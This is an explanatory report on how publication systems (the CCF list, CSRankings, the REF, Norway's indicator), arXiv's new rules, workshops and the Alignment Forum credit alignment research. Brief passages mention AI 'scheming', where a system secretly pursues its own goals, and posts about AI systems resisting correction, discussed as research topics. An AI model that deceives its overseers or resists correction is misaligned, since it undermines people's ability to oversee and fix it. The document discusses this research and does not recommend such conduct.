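The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, sorts recommended conferences and journals into classes A, B and C within each branch of computing. NeurIPS is in class A for artificial intelligence. The list covers full papers, so a workshop paper does not share the class of its host conference, and preprints and forum posts have no class.

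Many Chinese computing departments refer to the CCF list in their own rules for awarding doctorates, hiring and promotion, although the list has no points formula and allocates no money. One department might ask for a single class A paper while another asks for three, or might credit only the first author. A researcher who wants to know how much a NeurIPS paper will count has to read her own university's rules as well as the list.

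CSRankings, created by the computer scientist Emery Berger, ranks departments by their professors' papers at selected conferences, using data from dblp. It divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a professor earns a quarter of a point for a paper with four authors. To combine areas of computing, the site adds one to the department's total in each area and takes the geometric mean of the results.

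This method favours departments with some strength in every area. Suppose a department has 10 points in databases and 1 in machine learning. Its combined score is √(11 × 2), or about 4.7. Hiring a machine learning researcher with half a point would raise the score to about 5.2, while hiring a database researcher with half a point would raise it only to about 4.8. An alignment researcher with a couple of main conference papers is therefore most valuable to a department with little machine learning.

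CSRankings gets its influence from applicants who use it to choose a doctoral programme, and from departments that want to attract them. No government uses it to allocate funding, and it has no formal role in promotion.

### One record under four systems

Suppose an alignment researcher has spent four years at a university. She has written two NeurIPS papers with four authors each, three non-archival workshop papers, four preprints, twelve forum posts and a report for an AI company where she also worked part-time. Her co-authors all work at other institutions in the same country, and none of the shorter pieces repeats the conference papers.

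| System | Conference papers | Workshop papers | Preprints | Forum posts | Company report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REF | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible if they contain research | Eligible if it contains research |
| Norwegian indicator | 1 point at level 1, or 3 at level 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CCF list | Two class A papers | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| CSRankings | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

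The three counting systems do not count 20 of her 22 publications. Her Norwegian score is 1 or 3 points, from two articles that each have a weight of 1 or 3, multiplied by √(1/4). This assumes that the proceedings count as a series. If each paper had an author abroad, she would earn 1.3 or 3.9 points.

The REF does not score her as an individual. Her department might submit five of her outputs, two or none, since the rules set no minimum for each person. A department that submits more than five from anyone is expected to explain why. Hers would probably submit both conference papers. If one of the preprints had changed how companies test their models, a panel could grade it higher than either conference paper, but only if the department chose to submit it.

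If she spent a free month turning one of the preprints into a third NeurIPS paper with the same number of authors, and it was accepted, it would add 0.25 to her CSRankings total, 0.5 or 1.5 to her Norwegian points and another class A paper to her record in China. In Britain, it might reassure her department without changing the panel's opinion of the research. A thirteenth forum post would add nothing under the counting systems and would help her in the REF only if it improved one of her submissions.

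The systems also credit large teams differently, which matters for people who work with AI companies. If a researcher were one of 20 authors on a paper, CSRankings would give her 0.05. A Norwegian university would get about 0.22 points for her share at level 1. The REF would count the whole paper if her contribution was significant.

### What changes without a university post

If the same researcher had worked independently for those four years, CSRankings and the Norwegian indicator would credit no one for her own publications, because she would have no department or institution. The CCF would still list NeurIPS in class A, but that would matter only when she applied to a university that uses the list.

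The REF is stricter about employment than about publication. To submit an output, a university must have employed a contributor to it for at least 12 continuous months, at a fifth of full-time hours or more, in a role that includes research. The output must have appeared during that employment, or the contributor must have done the research there, normally within the two years before the output appeared. Visiting and honorary positions do not normally count, and neither does work that a doctoral student wrote alone.

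Bournemouth University told its staff that in the 2021 assessment, a university could submit work a researcher had published as an independent scholar before it hired her, as long as it employed her on the census date. The REF 2029 rules end this for ordinary papers. The aim is for universities to hire people for the work they will do next, and to stop recruiting researchers with finished papers shortly before the deadline.

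This makes formal publication less valuable to an independent researcher who hopes to join a British university. Her new department could not submit her preprints or NeurIPS papers from before she arrived. The conference papers might still persuade it to hire her, but only as evidence of what she could produce in future. By contrast, an American department that made her a professor would immediately receive her existing half point in CSRankings.

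An exception covers very long works and projects that involved sustained, intense activity, usually over five years or more. A university may submit such work if the researcher started working there within five years of its publication. The university has to justify the claim in 100 words, and if the panel disagrees, the work goes unclassified. Farrand Carrapico and Wolff describe these submissions as high-risk. A dataset built over six years might be worth the risk, but a series of forum posts probably would not be.

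Independent researchers can still feel the pressure through their co-authors. If a co-author works at a British university and contributed enough, that university can submit the whole paper to the national assessment. A co-author who is a professor in the United States earns a quarter of a point in the ranking if the paper appears at NeurIPS, and nothing if it remains a preprint. The independent researcher may be happy to leave the paper on arXiv, but the professor has a reason to suggest submitting it again.

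### Is it better to count or to read?

Counting papers takes little work once a country has a register of venues and a database of papers, because a computer can calculate the points. The REF panels in 2021, by contrast, had to assess more than 185,000 outputs. Researchers can also work out in advance how many points a paper will receive, whereas a REF panel meets years after the work appears and does not say beforehand how it will rate it.

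Counting papers also gives a researcher some protection from hostile evaluators, as reviewed papers can in a tenure case. But people still decide which venues to approve and which to put in the top class, and a new field with few representatives may do badly in those decisions.

This kind of indicator uses a paper's venue as a proxy for its quality. Two papers from the same conference earn the same credit even if one turns out to be wrong, and an important preprint earns nothing. Such errors may matter less when a government compares universities with thousands of papers each, because many of the errors will cancel out. They matter a great deal to a researcher with two papers, which is the best reason not to use an institutional indicator to decide promotions.

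The strongest evidence that assessment affects publishing comes from Britain, where assessors read the submitted work. Over successive exercises, engineers switched from submitting mainly conference papers to submitting mainly journal articles, and social scientists switched from books to articles. The changes were similar across subjects and institutions. Assessment can evidently push researchers towards journals even when no rule favours them. Citation data became much easier to obtain in the 1990s, and ideas about what counted as evidence of excellence probably changed too.

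These are records of what universities chose to submit, though, and academics may have written the same mixture of work as before. The same limitation applies to the fall in non-traditional outputs between 2014 and 2021. Haugen and Sandnes showed that Norway's formula rewarded adding authors to papers, but this does not prove that anyone did so.

Norway should eventually provide a better test, because it has removed the funding tied to publications but still collects the figures. Preliminary numbers in the University of Bergen's *Vitenskapelige publikasjoner ved UiB* (2025) show that publications fell by 3% in 2024 and points by 4%, while level 2 publications rose by 2%. This is consistent with researchers no longer writing minor papers to earn points, but the change is small and covers one university in one year, and Bergen's author shares had already been low since 2021.

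## Preprints and workshop papers in machine learning

CSRankings, the China Computer Federation's list and Norway's indicator give no credit for preprints, yet researchers keep posting more of them. Boboris reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. Part of the recent growth comes from AI tools that make papers quicker to produce. But preprints were popular in computing long before AI tools could write papers, and researchers have other reasons for posting them.

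### What computing researchers say about preprints

Zhou and colleagues published interviews with 15 people in November 2025, having recruited most by direct email and a few through the social media site X. Seven were doctoral students and one was a master's student. The others were a postdoc, three assistant professors, an associate professor, a full professor and a software engineer. Eight worked on AI, four on human-computer interaction (how people use computers) and three on both. Five posted everything they wrote as preprints, two had never posted a preprint, and the other eight posted some of their papers.

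| What participants said | Participants (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Visibility is an important reason to post preprints | 13 |
| Peer review is poor or too strict | 11 |
| Preprints lack quality control | 10 |
| Preprinting is a norm in their community | 9 |
| Peer review takes too long | 7 |
| Preprints lack formal recognition | 5 |

The norm of posting preprints seems to spread without much discussion. One doctoral student learned it from her adviser, though they never formally discussed it. Two professors complained about slow publication. An associate professor had a paper rejected after two years and a minor revision, and an assistant professor waited almost two years for an accepted article to appear online.

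Delays like these matter most to people looking for work. The same assistant professor said she could not accept such a wait while on the job market. A doctoral student said tenure-track posts were getting harder to win, and that preprints made it easier to show work to employers and funders. Another said companies read papers still under review, and that "for beginners, even one paper really matters". The new assistant professor who wanted citations before his annual reviews also recommended preprints to early-career researchers applying for grants and fellowships.

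Five participants complained that academic evaluations, tenure decisions and grant reviews often ignore preprints. A preprint still helps when someone reads it and forms an opinion of the work, as a company recruiter or future supervisor might. It helps much less when an applicant has to list peer-reviewed publications on a form.

The interviews show how preprints can help or fail to help a career, but not how often. Nine of the 15 participants called preprinting a norm, but even if they had been chosen at random, that result would be consistent with anywhere from about 32% to 84% of the field sharing that view. Zhou and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and they acknowledge that their sample leans towards doctoral students and people with strong opinions. All but the software engineer studied or worked at universities, and the study does not discuss alignment research, so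 it is weak evidence about independent researchers, who may have only preprints to show.

### How many preprints reach a reviewed venue

Zhou and colleagues took the 77% estimate for computer science preprints on arXiv from *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, *Scientometrics*, 2020). The estimate therefore describes papers posted before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and before arXiv's submissions doubled in two years.

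The share of preprints that are later published in a reviewed venue may well be lower today. Much of the new material may be too weak for any such venue, and reviewers were already struggling to keep up. But conferences have also grown. The current share would be hard to measure even with good data, because recent preprints have had less time to get through review.

The average is also a poor guide to any one paper's chances, because preprints go without formal publication for different reasons. The full professor in the interviews, with more than 30 years of research experience, said that some people use arXiv for papers that nobody will accept. The master's student pointed out that some famous papers never got into a conference, and that everyone now treats the preprint as the real paper. An alignment group that never submits its work anywhere will have a publication rate of zero, however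 good the work is. An evaluator who sees only an arXiv number can't tell which reason applies.

### Why authors send papers to workshops

Workshops let authors get comments on a paper while they can still change it. Suppose the researcher who found that harmless training can undo refusals sends a short version to a NeurIPS workshop in August. The reviewers may notice that she tested only one model. At the workshop, someone who has tried the same experiment may tell her that the effect disappears with a different training setting. She can then run more tests and, because the workshop is non-archival, submit a full paper to a main conference.

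In the meantime she can list the workshop on her CV. This helps a student applying for a doctorate or a first job, who may have no other reviewed paper. How much it helps depends on the reader. Each workshop's organisers decide how selective to be, and the CV does not show whether they accepted a quarter of the submissions or nearly all of them. If the organisers publish an acceptance rate, she should include it.

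A workshop paper can also become influential. One doctoral student told Zhou and colleagues that her most cited paper was a workshop preprint, ahead of her papers in prestigious conferences and journals. She had posted it on arXiv because the workshop had no proceedings and she wanted to find collaborators. This gave her a permanent copy that people could cite after the one-day workshop ended. A workshop author who doesn't post to arXiv may have no public record of the paper once the workshop's website disappears.

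The disadvantage of workshop papers is that, after presenting one, a researcher can easily start something new and never write the full paper. A college tenure committee could reasonably regard five such papers as five unfinished projects.

### Who can post on arXiv

arXiv has become harder to use since October 2025, especially for newcomers without a university post. A first-time submitter used to need only an email address from a university or other reputable research institution. Since 21 January 2026, according to Jones (2026), first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

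An endorser must have written a certain number of arXiv papers in the relevant area that were submitted between three months and five years ago. Endorsing is much less work than reviewing. The endorser should know the author or look at the paper, and check that it suits the section, but does not have to verify the results. arXiv asks authors not to email large numbers of possible endorsers at once.

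In mathematics, arXiv may still endorse some newcomers automatically. According to its page *Math Endorsement*, they must have an institutional email address and have claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted. An independent mathematician with a co-authored paper but only a personal email address therefore has to find an endorser. If the computer science section applies the same rules, an independent alignment researcher with the same credentials needs one too.

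The formal requirement has hardly changed for researchers without a university address, who already needed an endorser, but they now face more competition because newcomers at universities need endorsers too. A doctoral student can usually ask her supervisor, while an independent researcher may have to ask a stranger. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus says he receives many requests, and more since generative AI arrived. He makes strangers pass three checks, starting with a LinkedIn profile on which they have verified their identity. This is a reasonable precaution, since an endorser's own reputation is at stake, but it means that access to arXiv can depend on one person's private rules.

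The *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that arXiv's endorsement system puts outsiders at a structural disadvantage. The researcher sent arXiv six questions about its governance and proposed a provisional route for authors without endorsers. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv reportedly replied that "we cannot make exceptions", though this is only the researcher's account. The letter appeared on Zenodo, which doesn't require an endorsement and gives each item a DOI. Researchers turned away by arXiv can therefore still post a permanent, citable copy of their work, but fewer machine learning researchers are likely to come across it there than on arXiv.

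An author whose paper is accepted at a workshop still needs an endorsement, but acceptance can make an endorser easier to find, because some of the organisers and reviewers will probably qualify and they have already seen the work. A co-author or a mentor from a training programme is even better to ask.

### What arXiv will accept

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has also required review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a point of view, to pass peer review at a journal or conference before they can be posted (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Authors can still post ordinary research articles before peer review.

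Workshop acceptance is not enough for arXiv to post a review article or position paper, according to an arXiv statement that a reader quoted in an online discussion started by dw64 (2025). The rule applies equally to professors and independent researchers, but it probably affects alignment more than most of machine learning, because many alignment papers argue about future risks or survey a young field. Our researcher could post her experiment on refusals right away. If she wrote a paper arguing that companies should stop letting customers retrain their models, a conference or journal would have to accept it first. She might be tempted to add a small experiment so that the paper looked like a research article.

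A university can soften the rule's effect. Stanford told its computer scientists that they could post their review and position papers in the Stanford Digital Repository and get a DOI immediately. Independent researchers have to use a service open to everyone, such as Zenodo.

Even without these restrictions, much of what alignment researchers write would be unsuitable for arXiv. Under its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv typically declines opinion pieces, proposals for future research, very short work, and undergraduate or high school research. Research agendas are common in alignment and could easily count as proposals, and a brief forum post with one interesting result may be too short. arXiv also expects research articles to be complete final drafts. Its moderators do not explain what is wrong with a paper, and in some cases arXiv will not consider an appeal until a conventional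 journal has accepted the paper.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited authors to submitting two new papers per calendar month. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle papers that authors produce with AI. The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, adds that rejected papers count towards the limit and that a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. This puts independent researchers who work alone at a disadvantage, because teams can share the uploading. Almost no one should write more than 24 papers a year, so the limit mainly affects people with a backlog. Someone turning twelve old forum posts into preprints would have to spread them over at least six calendar months, and longer if arXiv rejected any.

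The most serious penalty is for careless use of AI. In May 2026 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if they submitted AI-generated text without checking it. Signs of this include nonexistent references and a chatbot's leftover offer to make further changes. After the ban, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, an author's submissions must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. This would harm a researcher who publishes only preprints more than a professor with a record of conference papers. The researcher would lose her main outlet for a year, and would then need to have her papers formally accepted before posting them there.

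### From preprint to formal publication

The usual next step for a preprint is a main conference. Review takes about four and a half months at NeurIPS, but many papers need more than one attempt. Amato and colleagues write that acceptance rates at leading computing conferences are often below 20%. If every submission had an independent 20% chance of acceptance, about half of all papers (0.8³, or 51%) would still not be accepted after three attempts, and the reviews alone would take more than 13 months at NeurIPS's pace. Real papers don't have equal chances, and authors improve them between attempts, so a strong paper should do better than this, but planning around a single review period is still optimistic.

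Many conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. This helps independent researchers, because reviewers can't hold the lack of a well-known employer against them. Posting a preprint first weakens this protection, because reviewers can find the paper online and see who wrote it. In *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) found that over a third of reviewers at two leading computer science conferences admitted searching online for papers they were reviewing. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) found that less confident reviewers tended to give higher scores to papers by well-known authors. But Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no advantage in acceptance from posting early.

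Conferences have generally become more relaxed about preprints. A doctoral student who works on language told Zhou and colleagues that ACL, the main conference in his field, used to forbid authors from posting a preprint or tweeting about a paper in the two months before submission, but had dropped the rule. Some journals still treat a preprint as prior publication, so authors who plan to submit to a journal should check its policy before posting one.

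Position papers must be accepted by a venue before they can be posted on arXiv, whereas papers reporting experiments can be posted first. ICML, another of the main machine learning conferences, ran a position paper track in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. The new NeurIPS track received 657 submissions (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025, *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*). Both tracks are part of the conferences rather than their workshops, so acceptance by either should satisfy arXiv. An author with an argument about AI risk therefore waits months for a decision before she can post her paper, while an author with an experiment can post hers immediately.

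Position paper tracks give prominence to arguments that would have struggled in the main programme. At ICML in 2025, Jaeho Kim, Yunseok Lee and Seulki Lee won an outstanding position paper award for proposing that authors rate their reviews and that conferences reward good reviewers, according to Robohub's *#ICML2025 outstanding position paper* (2025). The tracks are less suitable for short or urgent pieces. One doctoral student in the interviews, who worked on AI and law, found it hard to get three-page policy briefs into conferences, so he used arXiv and his own blog. Under its current rules, arXiv could well refuse such a brief because it is a position paper or because it is too short.

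*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* suits authors who don't want to plan their work around deadlines. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, rather than which submissions are most important. This helps careful replications and negative results, which a conference reviewer might dismiss as not new enough. Authors who publish there may still be able to present their work at NeurIPS, but conferences are a better choice for those who care about CSRankings.

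An author should update the arXiv entry when a venue accepts the paper. A full professor complained that Google Scholar favours arXiv versions, which makes the reviewed ones harder to find. An evaluator who clicks through to an entry that doesn't mention the acceptance may conclude that nobody has reviewed the paper.

### Whether acceptance still matters

Adam Gleave, who founded the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter by the time it takes place. He suggested that researchers whose influence depends on social media have less reason to publish at NeurIPS or ICML. Several people Zhou and colleagues interviewed held broadly similar views. One doctoral student no longer looked through conference proceedings, because he cared whether a paper was relevant to his work, not whether it had been reviewed. Another compared arXiv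 to insurance, saying that people who can't find your paper will cite someone else's.

But Gleave was talking about the big papers. Another doctoral student said that people tend to read and cite papers from famous groups, and that less privileged groups may struggle to be seen. Most preprints by unknown authors attract little attention on social media, so a conference may be these authors' best chance of reaching new readers. Preprints and conferences can also work together. One assistant professor noticed that more people came to his conference sessions after he started posting papers on arXiv.

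Researchers also seek acceptance to improve their job prospects. The master's student told Zhou and colleagues that "you need three or more papers from top-tier conferences to get a job". This was his impression, not an employer's rule, and it fits poorly with the doctoral student's experience that companies read papers still under review. His claim is more plausible for university posts, where preprints often count for less with tenure committees and a department may want papers that improve its ranking. Nobody seems to have compared otherwise similar candidates with and without conference acceptances, which would be difficult because researchers whose papers are accepted are often stronger in other ways too.

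Acceptance may also be becoming weaker evidence of a paper's quality. Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand their reviewing to ChatGPT, and that ICML extended its statement on publication ethics to condemn this. Specialists can read the paper themselves, but a dean or a historian on a college committee is more likely to keep trusting the conference's name. An acceptance could therefore still help a researcher's career after it has lost much of its value as evidence.

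Avoiding conferences can also harm the research. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, do not engage meaningfully with mainstream academic venues and tend to rediscover existing methods. A good reviewer would have pointed them to the earlier work, though a poor one might ask for irrelevant citations, as happened to a doctoral student in the interviews.

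Most researchers writing ordinary research articles can post a preprint now and submit the same paper at the next deadline, so their choice is less stark than Gleave's remark suggests. The main drawback of submitting is the time it takes to write for reviewers and answer them, perhaps several times. A doctoral student who wants a university job should probably accept that. A researcher who already has a secure post at a nonprofit, and who expects the important decisions about AI within two years, could reasonably spend the time on another experiment.

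## The Alignment Forum and LessWrong as places to publish

Some alignment researchers post their results only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum and never turn them into a preprint or conference paper. Neither site gives posts a DOI or gets them into Scopus. Many of these researchers will never face a tenure committee, which would think this a strange way to build a career, and the people whose opinion matters to them often read the same two sites.

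### Why the field built a forum instead of a journal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit from which much of modern alignment research grew, ran a small site for alignment researchers called the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the site to about 2015. LessWrong's team announced a beta version of its replacement, the AI Alignment Forum, on 10 July 2018 and officially launched it on 29 October.

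Arnold, in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, credited open discussion on LessWrong with helping newcomers catch up, but thought researchers also had needs "best met with a semi-private forum". Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, explained that established researchers would get a place for specialist discussion, while newcomers could read everything on LessWrong, comment there and prove themselves.

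The team wrote in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) that journals or conferences might once have been the best way to bring a field together, but that a good forum can publish work immediately, let many readers rate it and make it easy to share. The team described the ratings as a kind of peer review. This is generous, because a reader can vote in a second without giving a reason, whereas a reviewer has to read the paper and write about it. Comments are closer to peer review, but they are optional.

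A forum also suited what researchers wanted to read. The team asked 34 people invited to the beta how often they would like to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant every week or two and 5 meant a third of all posts. New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions 4.1. A conference would reject most of that informal discussion because it does not report a finished result. The survey was small and covered only invited users, but it suggests that a journal would have met only part of the demand.

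The Alignment Forum's team hoped it would become the field's archive, but a web page lasts only as long as somebody maintains it. LessWrong's team took this seriously in 2018, when Habryka promised to import everything from MIRI's old forum and forward the old addresses to the new site. Researchers who publish on the Alignment Forum depend on any future owner being as careful.

### Who decides what appears on the Forum

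Anyone can post on LessWrong, but the Alignment Forum is selective. Its 2021 rules, still on the site in November 2026, describe a group of about 50 to 100 members who can post without review and promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong to the Forum. The team did not expect this group to grow quickly, though its size may well have changed since 2021.

Suppose the researcher who found that harmless training can undo refusals is not a member of the Alignment Forum. She can post her finding on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes it to the Forum. Since August 2021 she has also been able to submit it directly to the Forum, which promises a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation if it rejects the post. The post appears on LessWrong in the meantime, whatever the decision, and the administrators can consider its reception there.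 If several members are already discussing it, the administrators will probably promote it.

The Forum's administrators can decide much faster than NeurIPS partly because they need to judge only whether members would want to read the post, without finding three people to check the experiment. A promoted post therefore seemed interesting and good to the administrators, but it may contain a mistake that a careful reviewer would have caught.

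Membership is much harder to get than promotion. Under the rules, even very good professional work on alignment is not enough. The team is likely to offer membership only after several existing members become excited about a person's research. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher complained about being refused after a long and opaque process. The Forum had published the researcher's survey of interpretable machine learning, which included summaries of 70 papers. The researcher had started the survey in August 2020 and finished it with Owen Shen in April 2021.

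The site's team replied to that complaint in the comments, saying that a member is more like a curator than an author because every member can promote anything to the Forum. The team invited only people it trusted who had a long record of good alignment work, and most people with posts on the Forum were not members. This is a fair reason for a high bar, but it does little to justify leaving applicants unsure how to meet it.

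Personal connections also seem to have helped applicants get in. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, someone who had approved several applications listed the usual routes. An applicant could write good comments that members promoted, do alignment work that made the approver recognise their name, or attend an event whose participants the team thought should become members. Two of these routes favour people who are already known in the field, whereas conference reviewers are not supposed to know whose paper they are reading.

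### What a post earns its author

The most visible reward is karma, the score that a post, comment or user receives from readers' votes. LessWrong shows a general score and a separate one from the Alignment Forum, so a post can be popular with LessWrong's general readers but not with alignment specialists. An employer who knows the two scores can tell the difference, but a university dean can't be expected to.

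Comments are often worth more. A reader may point out a missing control experiment on the day the post appears, while the author is still working on the code. One commenter who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong thought its system was far better than a journal's, because experts discuss posts in public, where everyone can learn from them, but discuss journal articles in private. This works well for posts that attract experts, but an author who gets only two polite comments learns less than she would from three competent reviewers.

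Forum posts can also lead to jobs and grants, because some readers hire or fund researchers. The Alignment Forum's 2021 rules describe its members as researchers at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and their collaborators. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is one of the field's main funders. If several members discuss an unknown author's post, she has the attention of people who could help her career. This can happen within a week.

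Being noticed matters because employers find strangers hard to assess. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that vetting applicants for his team, Dovetail, was much easier when he already knew the person than when they were "a random person from the internet". A record of good posts and comments is one way for a researcher to become known. Grantmakers can also use posts as a sample of how an applicant thinks.

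These rewards depend on the reader knowing the forum. Outside the field, an association with LessWrong can even harm an author whose experiment is sound. Transformer notes that the site also hosts posts about transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", and Krueger has written that some claims popular on it lead established academics to see its users as overconfident and ignorant.

### Krueger's case for writing papers

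David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, set out the case against relying on forums in a 2023 LessWrong post. He described, in a deliberately simplified form, a few conversations from the year before with safety researchers outside universities. He had told them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning venues. As Transformer reports, he heard three reasons for not doing so, and he had an answer to each:

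| Reason for not publishing | Krueger's answer |
|---|---|
| "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." | People they had never met might have useful expertise, and machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety |
| "We don't know how to write ML papers." | They should learn, or hire people who could help |
| "We are all too busy with other things and nobody wants to." | Funders should make their money conditional on work that outsiders can read and judge |

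In his last answer, he attributes the habit of publishing on forums to incentives. A researcher whose grants arrive whether or not she writes papers has little reason to do the slow, unpleasant work of writing them. One commenter doubted that much would change if another dozen people depended on funding that requires publications, since thousands of academics already do. Another replied that those thousands are not paid to work on the right problems.

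Krueger also offered what he called a cynical thought, that a group protects itself from competition by not publishing. People who want to work on the same topic have to come and talk to the group, and more skilled researchers are less likely to arrive and make its work obsolete. Several readers objected that anybody can follow a link to a forum post, and that a paywalled journal is a better barrier than a free website. Others thought a simpler explanation was that writing in an academic style and dealing with reviewers is tedious, so people may exaggerate how much effort it would take. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of not publishing, not accusing anyone of planning it.

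A link lets a machine learning researcher open a forum post, but she still has to know that the post exists and be able to understand it. One commenter had shown LessWrong articles to people who worked in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and took that as a bad sign. Others could not connect the argument to any code or mathematics, so they could not judge whether it was right. An academic who had moved into mainstream machine learning agreed that forum research was often harder to follow than papers, even though they had hated how papers are written to impress reviewers.

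### A researcher who chose not to write papers

The most detailed defence of posting came from a full-time alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience. After two years he had not written a peer-reviewed paper about alignment and had no immediate plans to, and he did not think it was a close decision. He accepted that Krueger might be right about the people Krueger had talked to. But writing papers takes time that researchers could spend on other things, and he saw no reason to assume that almost everyone was misjudging the trade-off in the same direction.

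He also wrote some posts for neuroscientists, without alignment jargon, and emailed scientists to ask for comments when he discussed their work. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on journal articles. Sometimes he read a paper closely and contacted its author, who said he might be the first person to read it that closely apart from the referees and close collaborators.

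This is a good answer to Krueger's worry about unknown experts, but a commenter who regularly wrote for both journals and forums pointed out that it depends on unusual effort. He thought the typical member of the community would be much better off engaging with outsiders in the same way, but that most did not. He also noted that the neuroscience-minded researcher had a PhD. Early-career researchers without one would find it hard to be taken seriously unless they had a record that outsiders could recognise.

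The same commenter thought that many posts were underdeveloped, and that authors wrote them carelessly instead of aiming for the clarity that would have made a paper fairly easy to produce afterwards. He found that he had to think more clearly when he wrote for reviewers. He also thought the comparison of effort overlooked the benefit to other researchers. An author does all the work of writing a paper, but most of the benefit goes to others who can build on it, so a researcher who considers only her own gain will publish too little.

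This last argument is strong when a result is useful to people outside the alignment community, but weaker for a speculative post that a handful of specialists will discuss and then abandon. The Forum was built in large part for such posts, and turning them all into papers would waste time.

Both men saw some merit in arXiv as a compromise. The neuroscience-minded researcher suggested that an author who wanted a serious-looking, citable document could post one there in much less time than peer review takes. The commenter who wanted more papers also recommended starting there, though he warned that authors would not get reviewers' feedback. Authors could still send the preprint to a journal, read the reviews and then decide whether to finish the process.

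Some participants thought that a post that looked like a paper could be ready for arXiv in under an hour, but others remembered moderators rejecting hastily converted posts. The compromise has become even harder since arXiv tightened its rules on endorsements and position papers. The advice still suits our researcher's experiment on refusals, but a conceptual post about why AI systems might resist correction could easily count as a position paper and need peer review.

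### How much time do papers cost?

People who argue for posting usually cite Marius Hobbhahn's estimate that even the fastest conferences take about three months. That is an eighth of the time left to someone who expects AI to transform the world within two years. But researchers can usually put their work online as a forum post or preprint before submitting it to a conference, so readers need not wait for the decision.

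The delay matters more when readers won't act until a paper has passed review. It can also make the reviews less useful, since a reviewer may ask for more tests on a model that its developer has already replaced. For most posts, though, the hours an author spends on the paper matter more than the months it spends with reviewers.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the Alignment Research Center. He told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." He was not saying that alignment researchers should stop writing.

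A rough calculation shows when this person has a point. Suppose our researcher needs six weeks to turn a post into a conference paper and answer the reviewers. If she has two years, one paper takes about 6% of her remaining time, which seems reasonable for bringing an important result to a new audience. If she writes a new post every six weeks and turns each one into a paper, she halves her research output. The neuroscience-minded researcher thought that aiming for conferences could cut some people's output by about half, or more. He is probably right about people who write many short posts, but they could turn only their best two or three into papers.

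Short timelines also strengthen the case for papers in one respect. If the important decisions are two years away, the people who will make them need to hear about alignment research soon, and many of them do not read LessWrong. One participant in the discussion, who had defended the honesty of researchers who didn't publish, argued similarly that the plan had always been to do the research first and communicate it at the right moment, and he thought that moment had come because the field was out of time.

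### Do academic rewards distort research?

Even a quick and painless review process might change what people choose to study. The neuroscience-minded researcher distinguished actual progress from visible signs of progress, and pointed out that researchers receive grants, jobs and status for the visible signs. Academics constantly complain that this leads researchers to choose fashionable topics, exaggerate the originality of their results, and split one piece of work into several papers. An alignment researcher who needs conference acceptances may drop an important conceptual problem because it will not produce a neat experiment before the submission deadline.

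He compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, who he argued should spend most of their time improving their models with other modellers, in whatever jargon suits them, and leave most of the public explanation to people who enjoy it. But the comparison doesn't support forums as well as he hoped, because climate modellers have journals in which other specialists check their work. His argument is a reason to give alignment researchers expert reviewers, as The Alignment Journal began trying to do in 2026, rather than to do without review.

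The commenter who wrote for both audiences agreed that researchers put too much effort into visible signs of progress. He worried that authors without reviewers can easily persuade themselves that they are making actual progress. Journal reviewers might quickly show them that somebody had already done the work or that the argument was incomplete.

Researchers who publish on forums still face pressure to follow fashion, because karma and the approval of well-known members are also visible signs of progress. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Whether or not he is right about interpretability, he describes a field in which a few influential people can steer many careers even where tenure committees aren't involved.

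Transformer also describes a paper on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that this research could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language some fifty years ago. It says that a small, overlapping group of researchers wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that people already worried about AI may read too much into ambiguous results. Peer review would not necessarily solve this, since an editor might choose reviewers from the same group, though outside reviewers would have less reason to agree.

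Academic rewards probably push alignment researchers towards work that is easier to measure, while the forum's rewards push them towards work that its regular readers already find interesting. A researcher who posts early and then submits her best results elsewhere has some protection against both pressures.

### What a literature review leaves out

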